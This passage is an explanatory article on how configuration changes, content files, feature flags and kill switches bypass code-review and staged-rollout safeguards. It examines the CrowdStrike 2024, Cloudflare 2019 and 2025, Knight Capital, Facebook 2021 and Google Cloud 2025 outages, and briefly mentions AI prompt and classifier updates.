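# Configuration and content updates that bypass code-level safeguards, from CrowdStrike 2024 to AI prompt changes

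## What a non-code update is and why it takes a different route

In a non-code update, the operator of a live computer system changes how it behaves without releasing new program code. The operator might edit a setting, send out a new file of rules, turn a feature on for some users, rewrite a chatbot's instructions or swap the model behind it.

Software companies safeguard code changes by having a second engineer review them, running automated tests, and releasing them to a small group of users first. Non-code updates often skip some of these checks. Such updates have caused some of the largest computer failures of recent years, including the worldwide crash of Windows machines in July 2024 after the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty data file. Companies that run large language models also change their products through prompts, filters, default settings and new weights, so it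 matters for them too which checks a change passes before it reaches all users.

### Kinds of non-code update

Configuration means the values a program reads from outside its code that determine how it behaves. A typical example is the number of seconds a web server waits before it gives up on a request. *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large services, loosely defines configuration as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior".

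A content update is a data file that an installed program downloads and interprets. CrowdStrike's security program, for instance, regularly receives files describing suspicious behaviour to look for on customers' computers.

A feature flag is a switch that a program reads while it runs to turn a behaviour on or off without a new release. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes a flag system that let engineers show a new feature to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A kill switch is a flag that quickly disables a whole component in an emergency.

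AI products have three more kinds of non-code update. A system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before the user's messages. A shop, for example, might tell its assistant to discuss only the shop's own goods. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks, reroutes or flags some of them. It might block a request for bomb-making instructions before the main model answers. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so replacing them replaces the model. In 2015, Facebook's engineers were already using configuration changes to deploy new machine-learning models for ranking its News Feed.

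The boundaries between code, data and configuration are blurry. Google's engineers point out that some systems use full programming languages for their settings, and that a data set can contain stored procedures as complex as an application. Even a one-line firewall rule may contain a search pattern that the server must execute against every request.

### The route for program code

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes what happened at that time after an engineer changed the code of the software that handles web traffic.

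She first commits the change to a version control system, which keeps every past state of the code. A build server then compiles the code into a runnable program. If that works, the system assigns reviewers, who read the change and approve it or send it back. After approval, the server builds the program again and reruns the test suite. A manager or technical lead then has to approve a change request before anything goes live.

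Cloudflare releases new code in stages. The code goes first to a data centre called DOG, which carries only Cloudflare employees' traffic. It then goes to PIG, short for guinea pig, which handles a small share of non-paying customers' traffic. From there it moves to three "Canary" sites in different parts of the world, which also serve paying customers, and finally to the whole network. The stages take hours or days, depending on the change.

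Google's release process follows the same basic stages. *Release Engineering*, a chapter in the first edition of Google's book on site reliability engineering (its term for keeping large services running), describes unit tests, which check individual functions each time someone submits a change. Google then tests the finished package as a whole in a separate environment. The canary, the first small group to receive a change, is usually a few copies of the program in live service. For a large public service, Google's teams may start with one cluster of machines and expand exponentially. For sensitive infrastructure, they may spread the rollout over several days and across regions.

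Review and testing are meant to catch faults before release. For faults that get through, the canary and the staged rollout limit the blast radius, the share of machines or users that a bad change can reach before somebody stops it.

### The route for a rule or a setting

On 2 July 2019 a Cloudflare engineer made a minor change to a rule in the company's web application firewall, which inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks attacks. The rule concerned cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page.

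At 13:31 the engineer merged the change, which a colleague had approved. At 13:37 the build server ran the firewall's tests, and the rule passed. At 13:42 the server began deploying it automatically, with no DOG, PIG or Canary stage. Cloudflare's written procedure for rule changes specifically allowed a global push. The change went out over Quicksilver, the company's system for copying settings to all its servers, and Graham-Cumming reports that 99% of Quicksilver's changes reached every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds. The rule was supposed to observe traffic without blocking it, but the servers still had to execute it, and it took down Cloudflare's main services for 27 minutes.

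So this rule went through review and automated tests, but it skipped the half of the release process that limits how far a bad change can spread. When a Cloudflare customer changes a setting in the company's dashboard, the change takes an even shorter route and applies worldwide within seconds.

The two routes CrowdStrike used in July 2024 differed more widely. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both. A new version of the sensor, the program on customers' machines, went through unit, integration, performance, stress and manual tests. CrowdStrike then installed it on its own computers, released it to early adopters and finally offered it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

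CrowdStrike released its fast detection updates, which it calls Rapid Response Content, through a different process from its code. Engineers filled in the fields of a template that had already been through the full process as code. An automated validator checked the result, and the company published it to the sensors without a gradual rollout or a way for customers to choose the version. CrowdStrike stress-tested each new template with one sample set of values. For later sets, it relied on that test and the validator. The company describes the file that carries these values as configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver".

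### How the split arose

The separate route for non-code updates began partly as good engineering practice. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, a chapter in a set of guidelines for building web services, requires developers to keep configuration strictly separate from code. The same code runs in testing and in live service, but database addresses, passwords and host names differ between the two. As a test of this separation, a team should be able to publish its code at any moment without exposing a password. The chapter recommends keeping such values in environment variables, which the operating system passes to the program, partly because developers are unlikely to commit them to the code repository by accident. However, a change to a value stored outside the repository does not go through the review that a change to the repository triggers.

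That chapter's definition of configuration is narrower than the everyday one, though. It covers only what varies between installations, and settings that stay the same everywhere belong in the code. Read strictly, it would count a detection rule or system prompt that is identical on every server as code.

IT departments' approval procedures also exempt some changes from ordinary review. ITIL (2011), a British government framework for running IT services, defines a "standard change" as a low-risk, relatively common change that follows a set procedure and is authorised in advance, such as a password reset. It doesn't require a request for change, the document that starts the usual process of review, assessment and authorisation, sometimes by a change advisory board.

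The software engineer Jez Humble, on his site Continuous Delivery (2010), argued that companies should use standard changes much more widely, beginning with every deployment to a test environment, because heavy approval processes were adding days to each release. He said this required enough automated testing, an easy way to undo a bad deployment, and source control for every change, including changes to infrastructure and database structure. The category survives in Metro State's *Change Enablement* rules, a university's version of the newer ITIL 4, under which routine changes still don't need a new assessment each time.

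With a standard change, someone approves a type of change once, and individual changes of that type then need no separate approval. Cloudflare's procedure for firewall rules worked in much the same way, although it generated a ticket for each change. Its staff handled 476 rule changes in the 60 days before the outage, about one every three hours, and people tend to want advance authorisation at that volume.

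Large internet companies meanwhile built systems that could deliver a setting everywhere almost at once. By 2015 Facebook's staff and automated tools were changing its configuration thousands of times a day to move traffic between regions, run experiments, adjust alarms and switch features on. Tang and colleagues describe a design in which a central server records each change and passes it to hundreds of intermediate servers. Every machine runs a small helper program that stays connected to an intermediate server and keeps a copy of the settings on disk, so applications can keep running if the whole distribution system fails. A change took about 4.5 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents.

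When that design began to struggle, Facebook's engineers aimed to reach millions of servers in under five seconds and raised the maximum file size from 5 to 100 megabytes, as *Location-Aware Distribution* describes. *MobileConfig*, by Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, reports that Meta's developers also make live configuration changes to apps on billions of devices, often thousands a day, without updating the apps' code.

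These same companies developed an approach called "configuration as code", which handles settings with the tools and habits that programmers already use for programs. At Facebook, engineers wrote small programs that generated the configuration files and kept both in version control. Tang and colleagues list four safeguards. The configuration compiler ran validators, which check that values obey stated rules. A colleague reviewed the change as if it were code. Changes that affected the website or apps went through tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. An automated tool then tried the change on a few live servers before the rest, a step known as a canary. The canary took about ten minutes, and everything after it took about fifteen seconds.

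Google took the same approach, as its engineers had come to see configuration changes as a potential source of instability. By its account, every method of distributing configuration files involves the main source repository and a strict code review. But according to slides on release engineering by Google staff, services that read frequently changing settings from an external store may lose the repository's integrated reviews.

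Google's later workbook adds three properties of a safe configuration change: operators can deploy it gradually, they can roll it back, and the system reverts or at least halts it if they lose control. *Configuration Specifics*, another chapter of the workbook, treats configuration as a programming-language problem because simple settings files tend to acquire loops and logic by accident. In a talk on why configuration is riskier than code, Wilkinson (2019), a Google engineer, recommended gradual rollout and fewer settings but doubted that testing configuration is worth the effort.

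### The usual reasons for the faster route

Operators give four main reasons for letting these changes skip steps. The first is speed, especially in security. Cloudflare deliberately exempted its firewall rules from its staged release process because attackers quickly exploit newly published vulnerabilities and customers need protection while they patch. In May 2019, it used this faster route to release a rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft SharePoint. Operators also need to make changes quickly during an outage.

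Non-code updates can also be reversed quickly. Facebook's engineers could disable a new feature instantly with a flag, and Google's engineers say that undoing a bad setting ends an outage much faster than writing a temporary fix.

Non-code updates also avoid recompilation. Changing code means rebuilding and redeploying the program, which can be slow and expensive, whereas a running program can often load a new value without restarting. CrowdStrike's content files gave its sensors new detections without changing the sensors' code.

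The last reason is that the people who write these changes may not be software developers. Threat detection engineers write CrowdStrike's content, and Google's engineers warn against assuming that the people who maintain configuration know general-purpose programming languages. A system prompt is ordinary prose, so a product manager or a lawyer can draft one.

### The evidence and who wrote it

Much of what the public knows about how non-code updates fail comes from incident reports, most of them written by the company at fault. Graham-Cumming was a Cloudflare employee, and CrowdStrike published its review five days after its own faulty update. These companies hold the logs, so their reports can be detailed, but they also choose which causes to stress and which incidents to report. Other evidence comes from outsiders who noticed changes in AI products, studies that count outage causes, controlled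 experiments on catching bad changes, descriptions of working release systems, certification rules for aircraft and medical devices, and the prompts and change logs that some AI companies publish. Only some of this evidence is independent of the companies, since studies that count causes often have to start from the companies' own reports.

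## Outages from security rules and data files

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare protect customers against attackers and send new detection data to very large numbers of machines many times a day. Three of their outages are unusually well documented because the companies published details that let outsiders follow what went wrong: the memory contents of a crashed machine, the full text of a faulty rule, and the database query that returned too many rows.

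### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The file that crashed Windows machines in July 2024 contained Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike released without the staged rollout it used for sensor code. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional subcommittee in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 content updates every day and sent them to all customers in one session (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, hearing transcript, 2025).

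The fault began in the sensor's code. On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which included a template for rules to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. CrowdStrike calls such a template a Template Type, and each set of values that engineers fill in is a Template Instance. CrowdStrike sends the instances for this Template Type to customers' machines in a data file called Channel File 291. There, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares the values with activity on the computer.

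According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition file listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values to compare with them. Any rule that used the 21st field would therefore make the interpreter try to read a value that wasn't there.

This mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months because of wildcards. A wildcard is a pattern that matches anything, so the interpreter doesn't need to inspect the value. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, and engineers had put a wildcard in the 21st field of each one. The stress test on 5 March used a Template Instance that matched any value. CrowdStrike released its first live instance that day and three more in April. All four worked, and none used the 21st field.

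On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more instances, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. An automated check called the Content Validator had examined both. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definition file stated, so the instance with the pattern passed. CrowdStrike went ahead with the release partly because the earlier ones had worked.

The crash came from an out-of-bounds read, a memory error in which a program reads past the end of its data. The sensor stored its 20 values as a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. Channel File 291 directed the interpreter to the 21st position, one past the end of the list, where it took whatever was in memory as an address. The code checked whether this address was zero, the usual sign of a missing value. It wasn't, so the sensor tried to read from it. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed,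 the address didn't point to valid memory.

When this error occurs in an ordinary program, usually only that program crashes. CrowdStrike's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and kernel code can't fail and restart separately, so the whole computer crashed.

Microsoft engineers examined crash reports that customers had chosen to share and confirmed an out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver (*Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, 2024). They also found signs that a crashed machine had read Channel File 291. They did not trace how the file's contents led to the bad read, so the explanation involving 21 fields and 20 values comes from CrowdStrike.

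CrowdStrike published the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It affected Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during that time. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and some emergency call centres lost their systems. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage caused $5.4 billion in losses.

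Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't repair the ones that had crashed. At first, staff had to fix those by hand, which was slow for organisations with few technicians nearby. Meyers (2024) said in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July and that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Operators value non-code updates partly because they can reverse them quickly. CrowdStrike reversed this one in just over an hour, but recovery took days.

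CrowdStrike's analysis lists six findings, each with at least one fix:

| What CrowdStrike found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Its build tools did not check the number of fields in a Template Type. | A check in the build tools, in use since 27 July 2024, compares the numbers. |
| The interpreter did not check that a value existed before reading it. | Engineers added that check on 25 July and corrected the sensor code to supply 21 values. They planned to release both fixes for existing sensor versions by 9 August. |
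| Tests of the Template Type covered too few kinds of pattern. | Automated tests now try a specific pattern in every field. |
| The Content Validator contained a logic error. | CrowdStrike planned new checks by 19 August. It also changed the validator to accept only a wildcard in the 21st field. |
| The company relied on the first stress test instead of testing every new Template Instance. | Every new instance now goes through its own tests before release. |
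| New instances had no staged rollout. | Each instance goes to a canary group and then to successively wider groups, with a pause after each to collect data. Customers also gained some control over timing. |

CrowdStrike accurately says that this content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but the file determined which position in memory a kernel driver would read, so a mistake involving the file could do as much damage as a mistake in the driver. Microsoft runs certification tests on each new sensor release using the channel files current at the time, so a file that CrowdStrike writes five months later hasn't been through those tests.

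Subcommittee members pressed Meyers on this distinction. He repeated that content updates "are not code" and said CrowdStrike hadn't treated them as code because they were strictly configuration information. He said the company had been treating them as code since the outage, testing them internally and releasing them in stages, and that he didn't believe this was standard in the industry.

Swalwell pointed out that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows machines in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates incrementally, adding a way to restore computers automatically to a working state, and removing code from the kernel.

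The value of the last of those changes is disputed. Meyers argued that security software needs kernel access to monitor the whole machine and to stop attackers from disabling it. Microsoft accepts these advantages but says kernel access reduces resilience, and it has moved some of its own services, such as reading font files, out of the kernel. Moving more of CrowdStrike's sensor out would not have corrected the field count, but a similar error might then have crashed only one program on each of the 8.5 million affected computers, rather than the computers themselves.

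### Cloudflare, 2 July 2019

A firewall rule took down Cloudflare's network in 2019. Cloudflare had released the rule in "simulate" mode, which its staff use to measure how often a rule would catch attacks or wrongly block legitimate requests, but the rule still used nearly all the processing time that Cloudflare's servers had for web traffic.

The rule contained a regular expression, a notation for describing patterns in text. Graham-Cumming reduces the troublesome part to `.*.*=.*`, where `.*` means "any characters, or none", so the pattern matches any text containing an equals sign. The two neighbouring `.*` symbols can divide the same characters between them in many ways, and Cloudflare's software tried those ways one after another.

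When the software tests the string `x=x`, each `.*` takes as much text as it can, so the first takes the whole string and the second takes nothing. No characters remain to match the equals sign, so the software goes back and tries another division of the text, which is called backtracking. It lets the first `.*` take only `x=`. The second takes the last `x`, and again no characters remain. The second then takes nothing, but the next character is `x`, which doesn't match either. Next, the first `.*` takes only the opening `x`, and the second takes `=x`, then `=`, and finally nothing. The next character is now an equals sign, and the pattern matches. The match takes 23 steps.

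Graham-Cumming gives the number of steps as the text after the equals sign gets longer:

| Number of x's after the equals sign | Steps to match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 20 | 555 |

The number of steps here grows quadratically. All four counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's, so doubling the length of a long string roughly quadruples the work. People often describe this kind of backtracking as exponential, meaning that each extra character multiplies the work. If the steps had doubled with each extra character, 20 x's would have taken about 12 million.

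Quadratic growth still takes a lot of processing time on a busy server. At 1,000 characters, the formula gives about a million steps. Strings that don't match are worse. A string of 20 x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, because the software tries every way of dividing the string, fails, then starts again from each later character. The start of the match and the points where the first and second `.*` stop can all vary, which gives 1,771 combinations for 20 characters and about 168 million for 1,000. The real rule also had other repeating groups before this part, so these counts illustrate the problem but don't measure the load on Cloudflare's servers.

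In 1968 the computer scientist Ken Thompson published an algorithm that avoids the problem by following all possible matches at once. It reads each character once, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Cloudflare's firewall instead used a library that backtracked and had no guarantee on running time.

A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use by regular expressions while reworking the firewall to use less processor time. The automated tests didn't expose the gap because they checked only whether the firewall blocked the right requests and let the others through. The faulty rule passed these checks and didn't make the test suite run longer.

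The first alert went off at 13:45 UTC, three minutes after the rule began to deploy. Cloudflare soon lost about 80% of its traffic, and staff at first suspected an attack. By 14:00 they had identified the firewall as the cause, and two minutes later somebody proposed switching it off worldwide. That took until 14:07, because employees log in to internal systems through Cloudflare's own products, which were down. A security feature that disables rarely used credentials had also locked some of them out. Traffic was back to normal at 14:09, and Cloudflare turned the firewall on again at 14:52, after testing the fix in one city.

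Cloudflare had a plan for reversing the rule, but it required two complete builds of the firewall and took too long. Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes that combined, including the expression itself and the slow alert, and cautions that settling on a single root cause may hide what happened. Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the safeguard, manually inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules and planned to move to a matching library with guaranteed running times. It also decided to release ordinary rule changes in stages, but to keep releasing rules against active attacks immediately worldwide.

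### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

In 2025 Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019, this time because of an automatically generated file. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The model looks at individual traits of a request, called features, and a "feature file" lists the ones it should use. Cloudflare (2025) explained in a report published the same day that a database query built a new version of this file every five minutes. The company sent each version to its whole network so that the model could keep up with bot operators, who change tactics quickly.

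At 11:05 UTC engineers changed database permissions. Cloudflare stores the underlying data in a database called r0, which users normally query through another called default. Users already had access to both, but when they listed a table's columns, they saw only those in default. The change let them see the columns in r0 too, as part of an effort to make permissions more precise. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it began to return duplicates.

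The software that handles web traffic allowed at most 200 features because it reserved a fixed amount of memory for them in advance. Only about 60 were in use. The oversized file exceeded the limit, so the program got an error when it checked the file. The code then called `unwrap()`, which in the Rust programming language stops the program if there is an error instead of a result. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

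Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. It says that the file "doubled in size", which would take it from 60 features to about 120, well under the limit. It also says that the permission change more than doubled the number of rows and that the bad file had more than 200 features. If the file normally had about 60 features, the number must have more than tripled. The mechanism is clear either way, but the common summary that a doubled file broke the limit doesn't fully explain how the file got that large.

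The intermittent failure also misled engineers. The database team was applying the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Cloudflare's network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. The company's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, also failed by coincidence, and the two together made staff suspect an attack. The gradual release limited how many database servers had the new permissions, but any one of them could produce a file that reached the whole network.

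The first errors reached customers at 11:28. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, but engineers initially focused on a storage service that was failing because of the underlying fault. At 14:24 they stopped producing new feature files, and by 14:30 they had sent an earlier, working version everywhere. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's December recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, but the times in the original report indicate around three hours.

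Most customers couldn't log in to the Cloudflare dashboard during the worst of the outage, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was also down. Some found other ways to move their websites off the network. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, quoted Aaron Turner of IANS Research, who said that several well-known sites went without Cloudflare for about eight hours and should check whether attackers had taken advantage. According to the same report, Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services.

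The same file caused errors for customers on the new version of Cloudflare's software. On the old version, traffic continued to flow, but the software gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used that score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing.

### Was configuration the cause?

In all three outages, the code contained a weakness before the day of the failure. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's fields had been on customers' machines since the release of version 7.11, and Cloudflare had lost its processor safeguard weeks before the 2019 rule. The instruction that crashed Cloudflare's traffic software in November 2025 was also already in place, but the roughly 60 features in use had not triggered it. In each case, the company then sent routine data to every machine at about the same time, and that data triggered the failure.

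Cloudflare's accounts of its November 2025 outage describe different parts of the same sequence of events. In its December plan, the company wrote of that outage and a shorter one on 5 December that "a wrong configuration took down our network in seconds". Its blog summarises the November outage as the result of "a bug in generation logic", meaning the query that built the file. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare apologizes after outage takes major websites offline*, chief technology officer Dane Knecht blamed "a latent bug". Cloudflare's 2026 follow-up, *Code Orange*, attributes both outages to "code that assumed inputs would always be valid".

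There is a reasonable case for blaming the data, because working machines stopped when the new data arrived, and Cloudflare's network recovered in 2025 after staff replaced the file. The trade publication SecurityWeek argued that the fault in CrowdStrike's outage lay in content from outside the driver, since Microsoft had evaluated and signed the driver itself.

CrowdStrike's content was consistent with the company's own definition file. The file defined 21 fields, and the engineers used the 21st. Part of the repair was to change the sensor code so that it supplied the missing value. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was more clearly at fault because its regular expression was badly written, although Thompson's algorithm would have handled it without difficulty. Cloudflare's 2025 feature file was also wrong, but the company's engineers concluded that the software should have fallen back on default values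 and let traffic through.

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* describes a standard template that records an outage's root cause separately from its trigger. The distinction is useful because blaming only the trigger can leave the underlying fault in place. In a fictional case in O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a search service for Shakespeare's works fails after someone discovers a new sonnet and users search for a word that appears nowhere else in the plays and poems. The report lists the root causes as heavy load and a fault that leaked resources whenever a search found nothing.

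On that approach, the configuration or content change triggered all three outages, and the root cause included a defect in the code. That doesn't explain why the failures were so large. CrowdStrike's defect took effect at the next named-pipe notification after the file arrived, so a canary group would probably have crashed soon enough for the company to stop the release. Mark Green, the House committee's chairman, said he thought gradual release would have prevented the outage. Gradual release would not have removed the mismatch, but the company could have found it after crashing a few computers.

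In the November 2025 outage, nobody had edited the feature file that brought down the network. A query produced the file automatically every five minutes, so a rule that someone must review every edit to a configuration file would not have applied to it. The last relevant human decision was a change to database permissions, which did what the engineers intended. "Configuration error" is also a poor description of this outage because it suggests that somebody entered a wrong value.

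## Outages from feature flags, kill switches and network commands

Operators also change live systems directly by setting a flag, switching off a component or sending a command to network equipment. These controls take effect within seconds, and many exist to make a system safer. But they have caused some very large failures, often by triggering code that had never run in those conditions or hadn't run for years.

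### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS system split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated a failure in SMARS and described it in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

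Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Part of that code counted the shares already traded for each parent order, so that the system would stop once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Engineers intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. An order with the flag set to "yes" went through the new programme on a server with the new code, but started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

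Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The mistake had no effect until orders for the new programme began on 1 August.

That morning seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth sent out child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, which pushed it "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company combined with another firm, GETCO, in July 2013, though some later accounts wrongly say that Knight went bankrupt. The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million penalty was the first under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

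Knight's attempt to undo the change made the failure worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly but did not reverse the flag that depended on it. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight's staff also had a warning. From 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

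The immediate mistake at Knight was an incomplete code release, though software engineers often cite the case as a warning about flags. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. A new flag would probably have prevented them too, since the old code on the eighth server would not have recognised it. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, so the case is as much an argument for kill switches as against reusing old flags.

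### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's outage began with a command to its own network equipment and involved two systems that help computers find one another on the internet. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as facebook.com into a server's numerical address. Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses other networks can reach through theirs. If an operator withdraws an announcement, traffic has no route to those addresses.

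Facebook links its data centres with a private fibre network that it calls its backbone. According to Facebook (2021), a command issued during routine maintenance to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected every data centre. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Communications of the ACM noted that the exact command, tool and bug remain uncertain, and Facebook declined to add to its report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether engineers could have tried the command on one part of the backbone first.

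A safety feature then took Facebook off the internet. The company had programmed the DNS servers at its smaller sites to withdraw their BGP announcements if they couldn't reach the data centres, because that usually indicates a bad network connection. This makes sense when one site has a fault, but the whole backbone was down, so every site withdrew its announcements at once. The DNS servers were still working, but nobody could reach them.

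Cloudflare's engineers saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. Martinho and Strickx report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that the name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 and returned at 21:20, five and a half hours later. Apps and users kept retrying during the outage, so DNS services around the world handled 30 times their usual number of queries. Facebook's DNS failed because its backbone was broken, although some accounts blame DNS for the outage.

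Facebook's engineers couldn't reverse the command remotely because both their normal connection to the data centres and their separate emergency connection were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported that employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's security log-in.

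Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, which it had deliberately made hard to enter. The routers were also hard to modify, even with physical access. Once the backbone was working, staff restored services gradually, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged equipment. They had practised for the loss of a whole region but never of the backbone.

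Facebook argued that the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right, but the outage weakens the argument that operators can safely send changes everywhere because they can quickly undo them. Undoing a change quickly requires a working route to the machines, and a bad network command can remove that route. Cloudflare's staff had a milder version of the same problem in 2019, when they needed Cloudflare's own failed products to log in.

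### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's cloud services use Service Control to check that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Every region runs its own copy, which reads policies from a regional database. Google replicates changes to this policy data worldwide within seconds. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

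On 29 May 2025 Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, which never came during the rollout. Reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares this to laying land mines across regions, since a staged rollout limits the damage only if something triggers the fault in an early stage.

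On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a new policy record entered the databases with some fields unintentionally blank. The new code tried to use the missing values without any error handling, so Service Control crashed, then kept restarting and crashing in every region. CrowdStrike's sensor had failed in a similar way a year earlier, when new data made old code try to read a value that wasn't there.

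Google had a "red button", a kill switch for the new checks. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had disabled its status page.

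Google blamed missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag. With a flag, engineers would have turned the checks on gradually, starting with Google's internal projects, and Google said they would have caught the fault in staging. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the code had been live for two weeks without a sign of trouble.

His doubt is reasonable, because a flag controls where code runs but doesn't supply the data that makes it fail. If Google had turned the checks on everywhere by 12 June without testing them with a new policy, the blank record would still have crashed every region. But a flag would probably have helped, because turning on a feature for internal projects gives engineers a reason to test it with a real policy. A bad record that arrived halfway through the rollout would also have crashed only the regions where the feature was on.

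The red button couldn't do this, because the new code was on everywhere from the start. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects Google's rollout plan relied on the button, since staff settled on it as the remedy within 10 minutes. A kill switch shortens an outage, but a flag that is off by default can keep most users from being affected. Google has since promised to put every change to critical programs behind such a flag and to copy global data in stages.

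### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days after its November outage, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The company's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and engineers began gradually raising this limit to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers decided to switch it off.

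They made that second change through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds and has no gradual rollout. The tool worked through a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run another set of rules. To disable the tool, staff used Cloudflare's kill switch for misbehaving rules. It had worked in earlier incidents and they followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule.

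The kill switch correctly skipped the rule. Because the rule's action was "execute", later code tried to read its results, which didn't exist because the rule hadn't run. The program raised an error, and visitors got an error page. The bug had been in the code for many years.

The failure affected customers who used the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software with its standard set of managed rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The change went live at 08:47 UTC and reached all servers by 08:48. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 and reversed the change at 09:11. Traffic was back to normal at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the start.

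Cloudflare had rewritten this part of its newer software in Rust, whose strict checks on data types prevent this kind of mistake, and customers on that version had no errors. In November, however, customers on the newer version were the ones who saw error pages, so neither version was safer against every bad input.

After the November outage, Cloudflare had begun work on releasing configuration in stages, with health checks, but hadn't finished. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software newsletter, said such a project could take months. It added that staging slows every later change, so smaller companies may reasonably decide against it.

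The engineers' decision to send this change everywhere at once is harder to defend. An emergency can justify a global change, but switching off an unused test tool was not urgent in itself. They skipped the careful process for this change, which seemed harmless, after using it for one that looked more dangerous.

### Old flags and untested combinations

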